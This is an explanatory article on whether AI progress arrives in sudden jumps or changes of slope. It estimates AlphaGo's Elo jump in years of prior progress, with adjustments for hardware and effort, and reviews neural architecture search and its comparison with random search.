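# Does AI progress come in sudden breakthroughs? AlphaGo, automated architecture search and capability forecasts

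## What is being compared

In a July 2025 paper, Xu, Liu and colleagues announced an "AlphaGo moment" for AI systems that design neural networks. Their program proposes new network designs, trains them and compares the results with little human help. They likened its designs to the move with which AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, startled professional players in 2016. They have since dropped the comparison and retitled the paper *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (2025).

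In March 2016 AlphaGo, a Go program from Google's AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, then one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. Its name has since become shorthand for an advance that seems to arrive all at once. Whether AI advances this way matters for forecasting, because a steady trend gives some warning of what the next system will do, while a sudden leap gives little or none. But people mean several things by an "AlphaGo moment", and evidence for one may be no evidence for another.

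### How a Go program chooses a move

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more of the board. A Go program takes in a position and returns a move. This task is unusually well defined. Dean (2026) points out in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* that the game involves no chance and the only reward is a win or loss at the end. A program can therefore simulate any line of moves to the end and know exactly who won.

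In principle, a program could examine every possible continuation and pick the best, but there are far too many to examine. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), the paper in which DeepMind described AlphaGo, gives about 250 legal moves for a typical Go position and about 150 moves for a typical game, compared with 35 and 80 for chess. That makes about 250^150, or 10^360, sequences of moves in Go and a little over 10^123 in chess.

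A strong program has to narrow this tree by looking only at plausible moves, and shorten it by stopping early and estimating who is ahead. The best programs before AlphaGo estimated this with Monte Carlo tree search, which plays many semi-random games from a position to the end and averages the results. These programs reached the level of strong amateurs.

AlphaGo kept the tree search and added two neural networks. Its policy network gives each legal move a probability, and its value network estimates from the position alone who will win. In each simulation, the program moves down the tree by choosing the move with the highest Q + u at each step. Q is the average result of the earlier simulations that went through that move, and u is a bonus proportional to P / (1 + N), where P is the policy network's probability for the move and N is the number of times the program has already tried it.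 The bonus therefore favors plausible moves that the program has rarely tried. At the end of the line, the program scores the new position by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of a quick playout to the end of the game, and it includes that score in the averages of all the moves that led there. When its time runs out, it plays the move it has visited most.

Dean, who teaches reinforcement learning at Cornell, describes AlphaGo as built from "fairly standard pieces". The 2016 paper supports this for the main pieces, since earlier Go programs already used AlphaGo's search method, and image-recognition systems already used the same kind of network.

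### Architecture, weights, data and compute

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations that turns an input, such as a board position or a piece of text, into an output. Its architecture is the set of operations it performs and how they connect. Its weights, or parameters, are the adjustable numbers inside those operations. Training is the process of setting the weights using examples, which are called data. Compute is the amount of arithmetic used to train or run the network.

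AlphaGo's developers changed each of these in turn, and the results show how easily an observer could credit the wrong one. They first trained a 13-layer policy network to predict human moves from 30 million positions. They then copied the network and adjusted the copy's weights through games against its own earlier versions. The adjusted network won more than 80% of its games against the original, with the same architecture.

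Data mattered just as much. When Silver and colleagues trained the value network on complete human games, it memorised the outcomes. Its error was 0.19 on games from the training set and 0.37 on games it had not seen. They replaced the human games with 30 million positions, each from a separate game that the program had played against itself, and the two errors were then almost equal, at 0.226 and 0.234. With more compute, AlphaGo also played better. The version that ran on 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors won 77% of its games against the version that ran on 48 ordinary processors and 8 graphics processors. Wider network architectures predicted human moves better but took longer to evaluate each position, which left less time for search.

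Language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, have the same four ingredients. Their developers measure the size of a model in parameters and the amount of training text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Training compute is roughly proportional to the product of the two. Xu and colleagues screened candidate designs using models with 20 million parameters, trained on 1 billion tokens. The largest models on which they tested their designs had 1.3 billion parameters and trained on 15 billion tokens, which takes nearly a thousand times as much compute.

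Most language models use an architecture whose central operation, attention, compares every token with the tokens before it. The computation required grows with the square of the text's length, so a text ten times as long needs about a hundred times as much. Linear attention is a family of designs that replace these pairwise comparisons with a compact running summary of the text. Computation then grows roughly in proportion to the text's length, though the summary may lose details that full attention would have kept. DeltaNet, the existing design that Xu and colleagues set out to beat, belongs to this family.

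Architecture search automates the choice of a network's layout. A program proposes a design, trains a network with it, scores the result against a baseline and uses the score to choose the next design. In the older form, the program picks from a menu of operations and connections that people define. Xu and colleagues removed the menu and had language models write the code for each new design. People still supply the training data, the computing budget and the definition of a good score.

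### Three meanings of an "AlphaGo moment"

A "sudden breakthrough" can mean a single advance that raises measured performance far above the earlier trend, a discovery that experts had not expected, or an event that changes what the public thinks AI can do.

AlphaGo has a good claim to the last two. Silver and colleagues wrote that people had thought a win over a professional player was "at least a decade away", and The Korea Herald's *On this day in Korea* reports that the result against Lee stunned the Go community and the public. Hassabis (2026), DeepMind's chief executive, puts the match's audience at over 200 million in *From games to biology and beyond*. A jump in performance is harder to establish because it requires a scale and earlier programs' results on that scale.

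In games the usual scale is the Elo rating. It comes from game results alone, and a higher rating means a better chance of winning, as Our World in Data's *Highest chess rating ever achieved by computers* (2024) explains it. In the standard form of the system, a player who is D points ahead of an opponent has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

with a win counting as one and a draw as a half. Equal ratings give 50%. A lead of 230 points gives 79%, the figure that Silver and colleagues quote for Go, and a lead of 460 gives about 93%. Only differences carry meaning: a step from 1,000 to 1,230 predicts the same results between the two players as a step from 3,000 to 3,230.

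Chess shows that an event can shock the public without any jump in the field's measured progress. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and the press treated it as a turning point. Yet *Historic trends in chess AI*, by AI Impacts, a group that studies the history of technology for clues about AI, found no jump worth ten or more years of progress in the Elo rating of the best chess program between 1984 and 2018. The most notable jump, in 2008, was worth four years, and new hardware probably accounts for part of it. The Swedish association that compiles these ratings runs programs on standard computers, so the series tracks chess software in general and does not show how far Deep Blue, a special-purpose machine, stood above the trend in 1997. The series does rule out a break in the progress of ordinary chess programs at the time of the match.

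The argon flash, which uses an explosive shock to make argon gas glow, is the opposite case. Few people outside the relevant laboratories have heard of it, but AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) estimates that it raised the maximum intensity of artificial light by about as much as a thousand years of progress at the earlier rate.

A discovery can also be surprising without being a jump in capability. Hassabis writes that AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind program that searches for better algorithms, had its "own Move 37 moment" (after AlphaGo's most famous move against Lee) when it found a new way to multiply matrices. The comparison is about the method's novelty, which doesn't show how much faster anyone can now multiply matrices. Move 37 itself astonished the commentators, but AlphaGo was just as strong a player before making it.

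Surprise depends on the forecaster as well as on the technology. An expert who has not plotted the earlier results can be surprised by a result that fits the trend, while one who expects a leap every year will not be surprised when it happens. AI Impacts therefore compares its cases with an extrapolation of past data rather than with how people reacted at the time.

Xu and colleagues compared their work with AlphaGo's famous move to make a claim about discovery, but a reader of the original title could easily have thought the claim was also about performance. In the team's own data, the number of record-setting designs rises almost in a straight line with the number of experiments, so the pace of the search looks more like a steady trend than a leap.

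### A jump and a change of slope

AI Impacts measures a jump by how many years early the new result arrived. Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago, had been growing by two units a year, and now reaches 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate. Only five years have passed, so the jump is 95 years. The group calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and anything longer large.

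In a change of slope, by contrast, the rate of progress rises and stays higher, and no single result has to stand out. The invented series below shows the rating of the best program in some game. That rating had been rising by 50 Elo points a year.

| Year | Old trend | Jump in year 3 | Change of slope after year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,050 | 1,050 | 1,050 |
| 2 | 1,100 | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| 3 | 1,150 | 1,350 | 1,200 |
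| 4 | 1,200 | 1,400 | 1,300 |
| 5 | 1,250 | 1,450 | 1,400 |
| 6 | 1,300 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 7 | 1,350 | 1,550 | 1,600 |
| 8 | 1,400 | 1,600 | 1,700 |

In the jump series, the program that appears in year 3 gains 250 points at once. That is five years of progress in one year, which puts the field four years ahead of schedule. The field then returns to gaining 50 points a year and keeps a constant lead of 200 points over the old trend. In the other series, the yearly gain doubles to 100 points and the lead keeps growing. Both series reach 1,500 in year 6, and someone who saw only that year's rating could not tell them apart. Two years later they differ by 100 points, and the gap widens by 50 points every year after that. The change of slope matters more in the long run, even though it never produces a year as newsworthy as year 3 of the jump series.

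Real technologies show both patterns, sometimes together. After the invention of the printing press, book production in Western Europe doubled every 43 years instead of every 104. Soon after the first jet-propelled car, the land speed record began to rise by 164 miles per hour a year, up from a recent rate of 1.8. Whether the record also jumped depends partly on the trend the analyst chooses. AI Impacts found no jump of ten years or more when it measured against one straight line through all the records, but it found four modest jumps, the largest of 25 years, when it split the history into several straight lines. Superconductors, materials that carry current without resistance when cold enough, showed both patterns at once. A compound discovered in 1987 raised the maximum working temperature by 140 years' worth of earlier progress, and the yearly gain went from 0.41 kelvin to 5.7.

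That last case also shows a weakness of measuring advances in years of progress. At 0.41 kelvin a year, 140 years of progress is about 57 kelvin. Had the field been advancing at 5.7 kelvin a year, the same 57 kelvin would have counted as a jump of about ten years. The measure therefore makes an advance look larger in a slow field than in a fast one. AI moves fast, so a ten-year threshold, which suits bridges and ships, is coarse for it. A system that arrived four years early would count for little on AI Impacts' scale but could still upset the plans people had made for those four years.

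### Three quantities with no exchange rate

A win at Go, a better neural network component and a more capable general system are different kinds of achievement, measured in different units. A Go rating measures only how strong a program is against a set of opponents in one game with fixed rules, so a program that gains 500 points has become no better at anything else.

Architecture research tests one component of an AI system. Xu and colleagues' best design beats DeltaNet by an average of 0.97 percentage points across fourteen accuracy tests, for models of one size trained on the same amount of text. That figure doesn't show how much the design would improve a complete commercial system, which also depends on its data, later training and compute. In AlphaGo, the policy network improved through self-play beat its predecessor, which was trained on human games, in more than four games out of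 five, yet AlphaGo played better with the predecessor. Silver and colleagues suspected that the predecessor proposed a more varied set of promising moves for the search to explore. In another case, small gains in how accurately a policy network predicted human moves produced large gains in AlphaGo's playing strength.

General-purpose systems have no opponent and no single score, so researchers either combine many benchmarks into one capability index or measure how long the tasks a system can complete would take a skilled human. A jump on either measure would mean that many abilities had improved together, which is a much stronger claim than that a system set a record at Go or outperformed DeltaNet.

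Each of the three therefore needs its own test. How many years of earlier progress was AlphaGo's advance worth, after allowing for the hardware it ran on? Has architecture search produced any comparable advance, measured against good baselines and simpler methods? Has the progress of general-purpose systems jumped, or only changed slope? A large jump at Go would show that AI can leap ahead in a narrow domain, though not how often. A jump from architecture search would be evidence about research feedback, in which better AI speeds up the research that produces the next AI. Evidence from general-purpose systems bears most directly on when they will reach a given level, but a forecaster who finds no jump there still has to decide how likely a first one is.

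## Measuring how large AlphaGo's jump was

In October 2015, five months before it played Lee Sedol, AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. The president of the British Go Association called the result a "large, sudden jump in strength". Brundage (2016), in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, quoted him just before the Lee match and argued that the advance was less sudden than it looked. Measuring the jump in years of progress requires a record of earlier programs, a rate of progress and a rule for comparing the two.

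### From a record to a number of years

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes such a rule. It comes down to four steps:

1. Choose a metric and collect the best value on record at each date.
2. Choose the stretch of the record that represents the current trend, and divide the gain over that stretch by its length in years. This is the old yearly rate.
3. Take the last value before the event and add the old rate for every year since. This is the value expected at the event's date.
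4. Subtract the expected value from the actual one, and divide the excess by the old yearly rate.

If the metric last stood at L, reached N after t more years, and had been growing by r a year, then

jump in years = (N − (L + r × t)) / r = (N − L) / r − t.

For a metric that grows by a constant percentage, the same sum applies to its logarithm.

Some of the rules matter a great deal for Go. The expected value keeps rising during years without progress, so a field that stalls and then catches up shows no jump. The analyst keeps the old trend after one surprising result and adopts a faster one only if the next result is also surprising. AI Impacts does not score a result if there are fewer than two earlier data points or if earlier data are probably missing. It uses the word "robust" only for clear departures from an established trend, because it is unsurprising when a new point misses a line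 drawn through scattered data.

In its list of research projects, which *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* quotes, AI Impacts calls Go ratings "adjusted for hardware" a particularly important example to check.

### Go programs before AlphaGo

Amateur Go players start at about 30 kyu, climb to 1 kyu, and then move up the dan ranks, starting at 1 dan. Professionals have a separate dan scale. KGS, an online Go server, ranks programs by their games against people, and its ranks are the best dated record of program strength in the years just before AlphaGo. Zen19, a version of the commercial program Zen, held 1 dan in 2009, 3 dan in 2010, 4 dan in 2011 and 5 dan in 2012, according to *Computers are very good at the game of Go*. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace plotted the same program's monthly tournament ratings and estimated that it improved by close to one dan a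 year.

An older set of results shows a similar pace of improvement. Until 2000, the winner of the Ing Cup, a competition for Go programs, got to play strong young players who gave it a handicap of extra stones at the start. Grace found that the handicap the best program needed fell by a little under one stone a year. The handicap fell unevenly, from seventeen stones to thirteen in one year and not at all for three years at another time.

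In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita, a Go programmer, extended the trend and predicted that programs would overtake the best humans in four years. Brundage points out that this was about one year too early. Some players expected it to take longer. In a forum thread from June of that year, *Computers reach 5d on KGS* (2011), one called the bots' progress stunning and guessed that better-than-human play was "maybe 10 years" off.

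Then the series flattened. Programs had reached 6 dan on KGS by March 2012, when the thread *Computers reach 6d on KGS* was posted. When Silver and colleagues ran their tournament in 2015, the highest KGS rank of the two strongest commercial programs, Crazy Stone and Zen, was still 6 dan. In 2014 Crazy Stone played a five-game match without a handicap against Franz-Jozef Dickhut, a 6-dan amateur, and won the first game but lost the match (Wikipedia, *Computer Go*).

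A second record comes from CGOS, a server on which Go programs play one another. *CGOS max rating graph* (Yamashita, 2020) charts its top ratings. On the full-sized board, Yamashita described slow progress up to 2012 and a "big jump" in 2016. The server was down from 2012 to 2015, so some of that jump may be ordinary progress that went unrecorded. On the smaller 9 by 9 board, he found that programs hardly improved.

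Neural networks had begun to improve Go programs again before AlphaGo became public. In December 2014 Christopher Clark and Amos Storkey published a network trained on professional games that, without any search, beat the older program GNU Go in 86% of games, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. A year later Facebook's darkfmcts3, the work of one or two people, held a solid 5-dan rank on the KGS Go server, two or three ranks higher than a few months before. In January 2016 an experimental version of Zen, reportedly with neural networks, briefly reached the 7-dan range. Brundage concludes that AlphaGo's rivals were closer to it than the comparison in DeepMind's paper suggests, though still clearly behind.

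### One set of ratings, many answers

Silver and colleagues rated all the programs in their tournament on one Elo scale, with about five seconds of computation per move. Crazy Stone scored 1,929 and Zen scored 1,888. AlphaGo scored 2,890 on a single machine and 3,140 on a network of machines, which put it 961 and 1,211 points ahead of Crazy Stone.

To turn points into years, the KGS series must be on the same scale. The paper equates one amateur dan on KGS with roughly 230 Elo points, so one dan a year becomes 230 points a year. Crazy Stone's rating dates from about the same time as AlphaGo's, which makes t close to zero:

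- One machine: 961 / 230 = 4.2 years.
- Many machines: 1,211 / 230 = 5.3 years.

If the version of Crazy Stone was already some months old when AlphaGo reached its rating, both answers fall by that many months. Using a different trend or a different last point before AlphaGo changes them much more.

| Trend | Last earlier point | Old rate (Elo a year) | Jump, one machine | Jump, many machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
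| One dan a year | Crazy Stone, 2015 | 230 | 4.2 years | 5.3 years |
| Average from 2009 to 2015 | Crazy Stone, 2015 | 192 | 5.0 years | 6.3 years |
| One dan a year | Experimental Zen, 7 dan, January 2016 | 230 | 3.2 years | 4.3 years |
| One dan a year | 6 dan, March 2012 | 230 | 0.6 years | 1.7 years |
| 2012 to 2015 only | Crazy Stone, 2015 | at most 64 | at least 15 years | at least 19 years |

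The average from 2009 to 2015 is based on a rise of five ranks in six years. In the row that starts in March 2012, the slowdown counts as a delay that AlphaGo made up. The old trend would have added about 3.6 ranks in the three years and seven months before the Fan Hui match, and AlphaGo's lead was 4.2 or 5.3 ranks. On this reading, AlphaGo put the field back on the schedule that Yamashita had extrapolated.

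The bottom row uses only the rate of progress during the slowdown. KGS ranks are whole numbers, so progress between two readings of 6 dan must have been less than one rank. The rate was therefore at most about 64 points a year, which makes AlphaGo a jump of at least 15 years. This is the only row above AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, and it depends on two readings of the same rank. A few slow years after a fast period are a better reason to lower the average, as in the row for 2009 to 2015, than to ignore the fast period.

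The assumed shape of the trend can matter even more. Elo is a logarithmic scale on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of winning by ten. Suppose an analyst fitted a straight line to the odds themselves, with Crazy Stone's odds against some fixed opponent set at 1. A program 230 points weaker, one year earlier, would have had odds of 0.27, so the line would rise by 0.73 a year. AlphaGo on one machine would have odds of about 253, a jump of roughly 340 years at that rate. This answer is absurd because the odds had been multiplying by almost four every year, which a straight line can't fit. AI Impacts avoids this by treating upward-curving records as exponential, which brings the answer back to 4.2 years.

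Handicaps in games against professionals, however, show no jump. In 2012 Zen beat Takemiya Masaki, a professional of the top rank, 9 dan, with a four-stone head start. In 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee, also a 9-dan professional, with no head start. That is a gain of one stone a year, about the same pace as in the Ing Cup challenges in the 1990s. The metric is crude, because winning an even game sets only a lower limit on the winner's strength, and AlphaGo may have been a stone or more stronger than it needed to be.

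The size of the jump also depends on which event is measured. AlphaGo improved between October and March, and Brundage puts Lee's rating at around 3,500. Winning four games out of five corresponds to a lead of about 240 points, which suggests that the version that beat him was rated near 3,740, although five games are too few for a precise estimate. Measured from Crazy Stone at 230 points a year, that is a jump of about seven and a half years. A forecaster who extended the same trend in October 2015 would have expected a program to reach Lee's level in the second half of 2022. The experts who predicted that it would take a decade were only a little more pessimistic than the trend.

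AlphaGo's public arrival as a whole was a jump equal to about three to eight years of prior progress, depending on which reasonable method is used to measure it. The record of that prior progress is too thin and uneven for the jump to count as robust in AI Impacts' sense.

### How much of the jump was hardware

All these figures compare programs running on different computers. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, which charts human-computer games since 1989, notes that one event in November 2014 used laptops with two processor cores. A year later, AlphaGo played Fan Hui on a network with more than a thousand cores.

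AlphaGo's search included quick playouts, which need a very fast way of choosing moves, so Silver and colleagues used a simpler model for them. This model took 2 microseconds per move and matched the human expert's choice 24% of the time. The policy network matched it 57% of the time but took 3 milliseconds, about 1,500 times as long. A single evaluation by the value network was nearly as accurate as averaging many playouts by the strongest policy network, and it used 15,000 times less computation.

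The team also ran the single-machine version with some of these parts removed:

| Version on one machine | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Search with quick playouts, no neural networks | 1,457 |
| Policy network alone, no search | 1,517 |
| Search with policy and value networks, no playouts | 2,177 |
| Search with policy network and playouts | 2,416 |
| All parts together | 2,890 |

Without its networks, AlphaGo was 472 points weaker than Crazy Stone, so DeepMind's ordinary search gave it no advantage. The networks added 1,433 points. This is strong evidence that the method mattered, but the two versions did not use quite the same amount of compute, because only the one with networks used the graphics processors.

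Brundage compared the same paper's ratings across machine sizes. With all 48 ordinary processors but only one graphics processor, and two seconds per move, AlphaGo scored 2,181, which is 252 points above Crazy Stone, or 1.1 years of progress at the old rate. It scored 2,738 with two graphics processors, 2,890 with eight, and 3,168 on the largest network of machines, which had 280. Extra hardware alone raised AlphaGo from strong amateur to professional level. Brundage inferred that the gain at equal hardware was probably real but much smaller than the headline gap.

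The version with one graphics processor is a harsh test, though. Its forty parallel lines of search all had to wait for the same processor to evaluate their positions, and adding a second graphics processor raised its rating by 557 points. It also had less than half as much time per move as Crazy Stone.

We can also estimate how much hardware Crazy Stone would have needed to match AlphaGo running on a single machine. Grace reports that doubling the computation gave earlier Go programs about 100 Elo points, and less at higher levels. A gap of 961 points is then at least 9.6 doublings, or nearly 800 times as much computing power. Crazy Stone ran on 32 processors in the tournament, so it would have needed about 25,000. For AlphaGo's hardware to account for the gap, each of its eight graphics processors would have had to do the work of about 3,000 ordinary processors. That is far more than is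 realistic, so most of the single machine's lead must have come from the method.

AlphaGo also used a lot of compute before it played. Its networks trained for about a month on 50 graphics processors: three weeks to learn human moves, a day of self-play for the policy network and a week for the value network. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how far compute used in training can replace compute used during play. He trained many agents with AlphaZero, a successor of AlphaGo, on the board game Hex. In the range where extra compute still helped, an agent with twice its opponent's compute won about two thirds of the games. Ten times as much compute in training could replace about fifteen times as much during play. If that holds roughly for Go, a comparison that counts only the compute used during play favors the program with the longer training. Crazy Stone had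 no comparable training, and its design could not have used it.

An adjustment for hardware has to apply to the earlier rate of progress as well as to AlphaGo's lead. The old rate of 230 points a year includes gains from the faster computers that Go programmers bought. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* quotes Grace's estimate that, across the fields she studied, better algorithms contributed 50 to 100 percent as much as better hardware. That would attribute one third to one half of the old rate, or about 77 to 115 points a year, to better algorithms. The 252 points that AlphaGo kept with one graphics processor then equal two to three years of earlier algorithmic progress, compared with 1.1 years at the unadjusted rate. If nearly all of the single machine's 961 points came from better algorithms, they equal eight to twelve years. Correcting for hardware can therefore shrink or enlarge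 the jump, depending on how much of the lead is attributed to hardware.

### A sudden rise in effort

Most earlier Go programs came from individuals, pairs or small university groups. DeepMind put 15 to 20 people on AlphaGo, including experts in computer Go, and gave them Google's computers. Brundage finds AlphaGo's progress less impressive for this reason, since a large team of experts ought to progress faster than a hobbyist. He thinks AlphaGo was perhaps a few years ahead of the reported trend, but doubts that it departed from a trend properly adjusted for effort, data and hardware.

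However, nobody had drawn such an adjusted trend beforehand, and an analyst with enough freedom to decide afterwards how much a larger team should have achieved can explain away any jump. Brundage's view did have some advance support. About a year before the announcement, experts at a game-AI gathering generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or another company could speed up progress in Go. Michael Bowling, who led the work that essentially solved one form of poker, told Brundage in early 2015 that superhuman Go was at most five years away. Rémi Coulom, Crazy Stone's author, expected it to take about ten. They may have disagreed partly about whether anyone would fund the attempt.

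Whether to adjust the size of AlphaGo's jump for the effort behind it depends on the purpose of the measurement. Someone studying how quickly ideas improve should compare teams of similar size. Someone forecasting when a program would beat the world's best player did not need this adjustment, because the win came early whatever the reason. That forecaster could have learned more from tracking budgets and hiring than from fitting the ratings more carefully.

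### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

In October 2017 DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games. Goodhill's *This Google AI just thrashed its former self at Go* describes its main simplification, the use of one network in place of separate policy and value networks. The program begins with random weights and the rules of the game. It plays against itself, and in each position the tree search visits the moves that look better more often. Training then moves the network's move probabilities towards those visit counts, and its estimate of the winner towards the actual result. The improved network makes the next round of search stronger, which produces better training examples.

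After three days of training and about five million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the original AlphaGo by 100 games to nil. Goodhill puts its rating at that stage above 4,000, compared with about 3,700 for Ke Jie, then the best human player. A larger version, trained for 40 days, reached almost 5,200.

AlphaZero, which DeepMind described that December, used the same approach for Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). In Go it won 60 of 100 games against the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days, a lead of about 70 Elo points. That was a small gain, and AlphaZero was important because one method worked for all three games.

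AlphaGo's later versions let us roughly track its own progress. Grace (2020) reports in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* that the May 2017 version, which beat Ke Jie, lost 89 of 100 games to the October version. That score implies a gap of about 360 Elo points.

| Date | Version | Approximate Elo rating | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | Beat Fan Hui | 3,140 | DeepMind's tournament |
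| March 2016 | Beat Lee Sedol | 3,740 | Four wins in five against a player near 3,500 |
| May 2017 | Beat Ke Jie | 4,840 | 11 wins in 100 against the October 2017 version |
| October 2017 | AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | 5,200 | Rating given by Goodhill |

The total gain is about 2,060 points in two years, more than four times the old rate. AlphaGo therefore brought both a jump and faster progress for at least two years. The new trend from October 2015 to May 2017 predicts a rating of almost 5,300 for AlphaGo Zero. Its actual rating was slightly lower, even though it beat an earlier version of AlphaGo 100 games to 0.

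These later ratings are less reliable than the earlier ones. They come largely from games between related programs, and a program that exploits its predecessor's weaknesses can gain more points against it than it would against unrelated opponents. But other programs did improve quickly in the same period. A forum post by Uberdude, in *Zen beats pro with 2 stones handicap, another at EGC?*, reports that Zen beat a 6-dan professional with a two-stone head start, a first for a commercially available program.

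### Move 37

The most famous moment of the Lee match came in the second game. On move 37, AlphaGo, playing black, placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally next to a white stone on the fourth. Go players call this a shoulder hit and usually play it closer to the edge, because a stone on the fifth line lets the opponent take a lot of secure territory beneath it.

DeepMind later reported that AlphaGo's policy network had put the chance of a human playing the move at about one in 10,000. The network had learned from human games, so this number estimates how unusual the move would be for a human, not how good it was. AlphaGo's search formula gives only a small bonus to a move with a low probability. AlphaGo chose the move because the positions that followed scored well enough over many simulations to make up for the small bonus.

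Move 37 is therefore good evidence that AlphaGo could find strong moves unlike those in the human games it learned from, but it doesn't show how many years ahead of the trend the program was. A rare move isn't necessarily a strong one, since a program that plays at random constantly makes moves no expert would consider. Measuring the value of move 37 would require playing many games from the same position, half with that move and half with the move humans prefer, and comparing the results. Even then, the answer would apply to only one position, while an Elo rating reflects thousands of decisions.

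Lee's 78th move in the fourth game is a counterexample. By AlphaGo's estimate, it had the same chance of being played, about one in 10,000, and it turned the game in Lee's favor. He went on to win, but nobody takes the move as a sign that human Go had suddenly improved.

### Chess, image recognition and the human range

AlphaGo's jump looks larger next to the other famous AI milestones that AI Impacts has examined. The notable jump in chess, in 2008, equaled only four years of progress, and faster hardware inflated it. That year, the Swedish rating list moved some programs to faster computers, and a new program, Rybka 3, took the lead. Grace notes that the average program on the list gained 120 points from the hardware change. Chess programs had been gaining about 50 points a year, so the new computers alone looked like 2.4 years of progress. Other rating lists kept their hardware fixed and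 still recorded a large rise, so part of the jump was real.

AI Impacts reached a similar conclusion about AlexNet, the neural network that won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012 and led much of the field to adopt deep learning. The winning error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 25.8% in 2011, then to 16.4% with AlexNet. At the earlier rate of 2.4 percentage points a year, AlexNet's 9.4-point drop would have taken 3.9 years instead of one, so it was about three years ahead of the trend. That trend is based on only two contests, the minimum AI Impacts accepts. AlexNet influenced later research far more than one would expect from three years of progress on one benchmark, which is another reason to assess an advance's importance separately from its size.

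Measured against the range of human skill, progress in Go and chess was slow. Grace estimates that Go programs took more than 30 years to get from beginner level, which they had passed by 1987, to superhuman level in 2017. Chess programs took about 49 years to cover the same range, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020).

AlphaGo crossed the top of the range much faster. Fan Hui was rated 2,908 and Lee about 3,500, a gap of roughly 600 points that would have taken two and a half years to close at the old rate. AlphaGo closed it in five months. Professional players occupy such a narrow band of the scale that a jump equal to a few years of progress at the old rate took computers from losing to strong amateurs to beating one of the best players in the world, with hardly any time when programs and professionals were well matched.

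## Testing whether architecture search beats random search

Unlike AlphaGo, an architecture search has no opponent of known strength. It trains thousands of designs and keeps the best, so it nearly always returns a good network, but so would a program that picked designs at random. The basic test of any search is therefore whether it beats random choice from the same options, with the same budget, over several seeds (the numbers that fix each run's random starting values and data order).

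*Neural Architecture Search* (Elsken, Metzen and Hutter, 2018) divides an architecture search program into three parts. The search space is the set of designs it can propose, the search strategy is its rule for picking the next one, and performance estimation is how it scores them. If random search uses the same space and scoring, any remaining difference must come from the strategy. Both searches should get the same budget, so that neither wins by trying more designs, and be run with several seeds to show whether the gap is larger than chance would produce.

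### A network that designs networks

Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, started the modern wave of this research at Google. Their main task was CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. The search repeats four steps:

1. A small network, the controller, writes a design as a list of choices. For each layer it picks a filter height and width from 1, 3, 5 or 7 pixels, a number of filters from 24, 36, 48 or 64, and the earlier layers that feed into this one.
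2. The program builds the network and trains it on 45,000 photographs for 50 epochs, or passes through the data.
3. It measures the network's accuracy on 5,000 other photographs and cubes the result to get a reward, R.
4. It adjusts the controller's weights so that choices that earned an unusually high reward become more likely.

The adjustment in the last step follows the average, over a batch of designs, of

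Σ ∇ log P(choice | earlier choices) × (R − b),

where the sum runs over all the choices in a design and b is a running average of earlier rewards. The gradient ∇ log P gives the direction in which to change the controller's weights to make a choice more probable. If the design scored above b, the controller moves in that direction, and if it scored below, it moves the other way.

The size and number of filters alone give 64 options per layer, or about 10^27 designs for a 15-layer network. The controller tried 12,800 designs, training 800 networks at once on 800 graphics processors. *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a survey of the field, gives the duration as two weeks, while *AutoML* (2019) gives it as 28 days. The search thus used about 11,000 to 22,000 GPU-days, where a GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day.

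The best design had an error rate of 4.47%. Zoph and Le, who had already tuned its training settings with a separate small search, then added 40 filters to every layer by hand, which cut the error to 3.65%. That was 0.09 percentage points better than DenseNet, a comparable hand-designed network with an error of 3.74%, a difference of nine photographs in a test set of 10,000. A more efficient version of DenseNet had already reached 3.46%. Hand-designed networks listed in the same paper had improved from 8.81% in 2013 to 3.74% in 2016, or about 1.7 points a year. At that rate, a gain of 0.09 points takes less than three weeks.

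The method did better on Penn Treebank, a small collection of text used to test how well a model predicts the next word. Researchers score this task by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is in effect choosing between, so lower is better. The controller designed a recurrent cell, the unit that a recurrent network applies at every word. A model using this cell reached 62.4, against 66.0 for the best earlier model, but it had 54 million parameters to the earlier model's 24 million. A version with 25 million parameters scored 64.0. Earlier models had improved by about six points a year since 2014, so the gain equals four to seven months of progress at that rate, depending on which version is compared.

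Zoph and Le ran a random-search control on Penn Treebank. Their controller's best model beat the best one from random search, and the average of its top models was also better. However, the search took too much compute to repeat over many seeds in practice. A hand-designed model with 24 million parameters later beat the cell their controller had found, reaching a perplexity of 57.3 with an ordinary recurrent cell and better protection against memorising the training text.

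### Evolution and gradients

AmoebaNet came from an evolutionary search, which keeps a population of designs, repeatedly copies a good one with a small random change, trains the copy and replaces a member of the population with it. This method doesn't require a controller, but each new design must still be trained, and the search used 3,150 GPU-days. Evolutionary search later produced the Evolved Transformer and Primer, two designs for processing text.

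DARTS, published in 2018, avoids most of the training runs by building one large network that contains every option. At each connection, the network computes all the candidate operations and takes their weighted average. These mixing weights are ordinary numbers, so the same gradient method that trains the network can adjust them. At the end, DARTS keeps only the operation with the highest mixing weight at each connection and trains the resulting network from scratch. All candidates share one set of network weights, which cuts a search to about five GPU-days. But a candidate's score inside the large network is only a rough guide to how well it would do when trained alone.

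### Giving random search a fair budget

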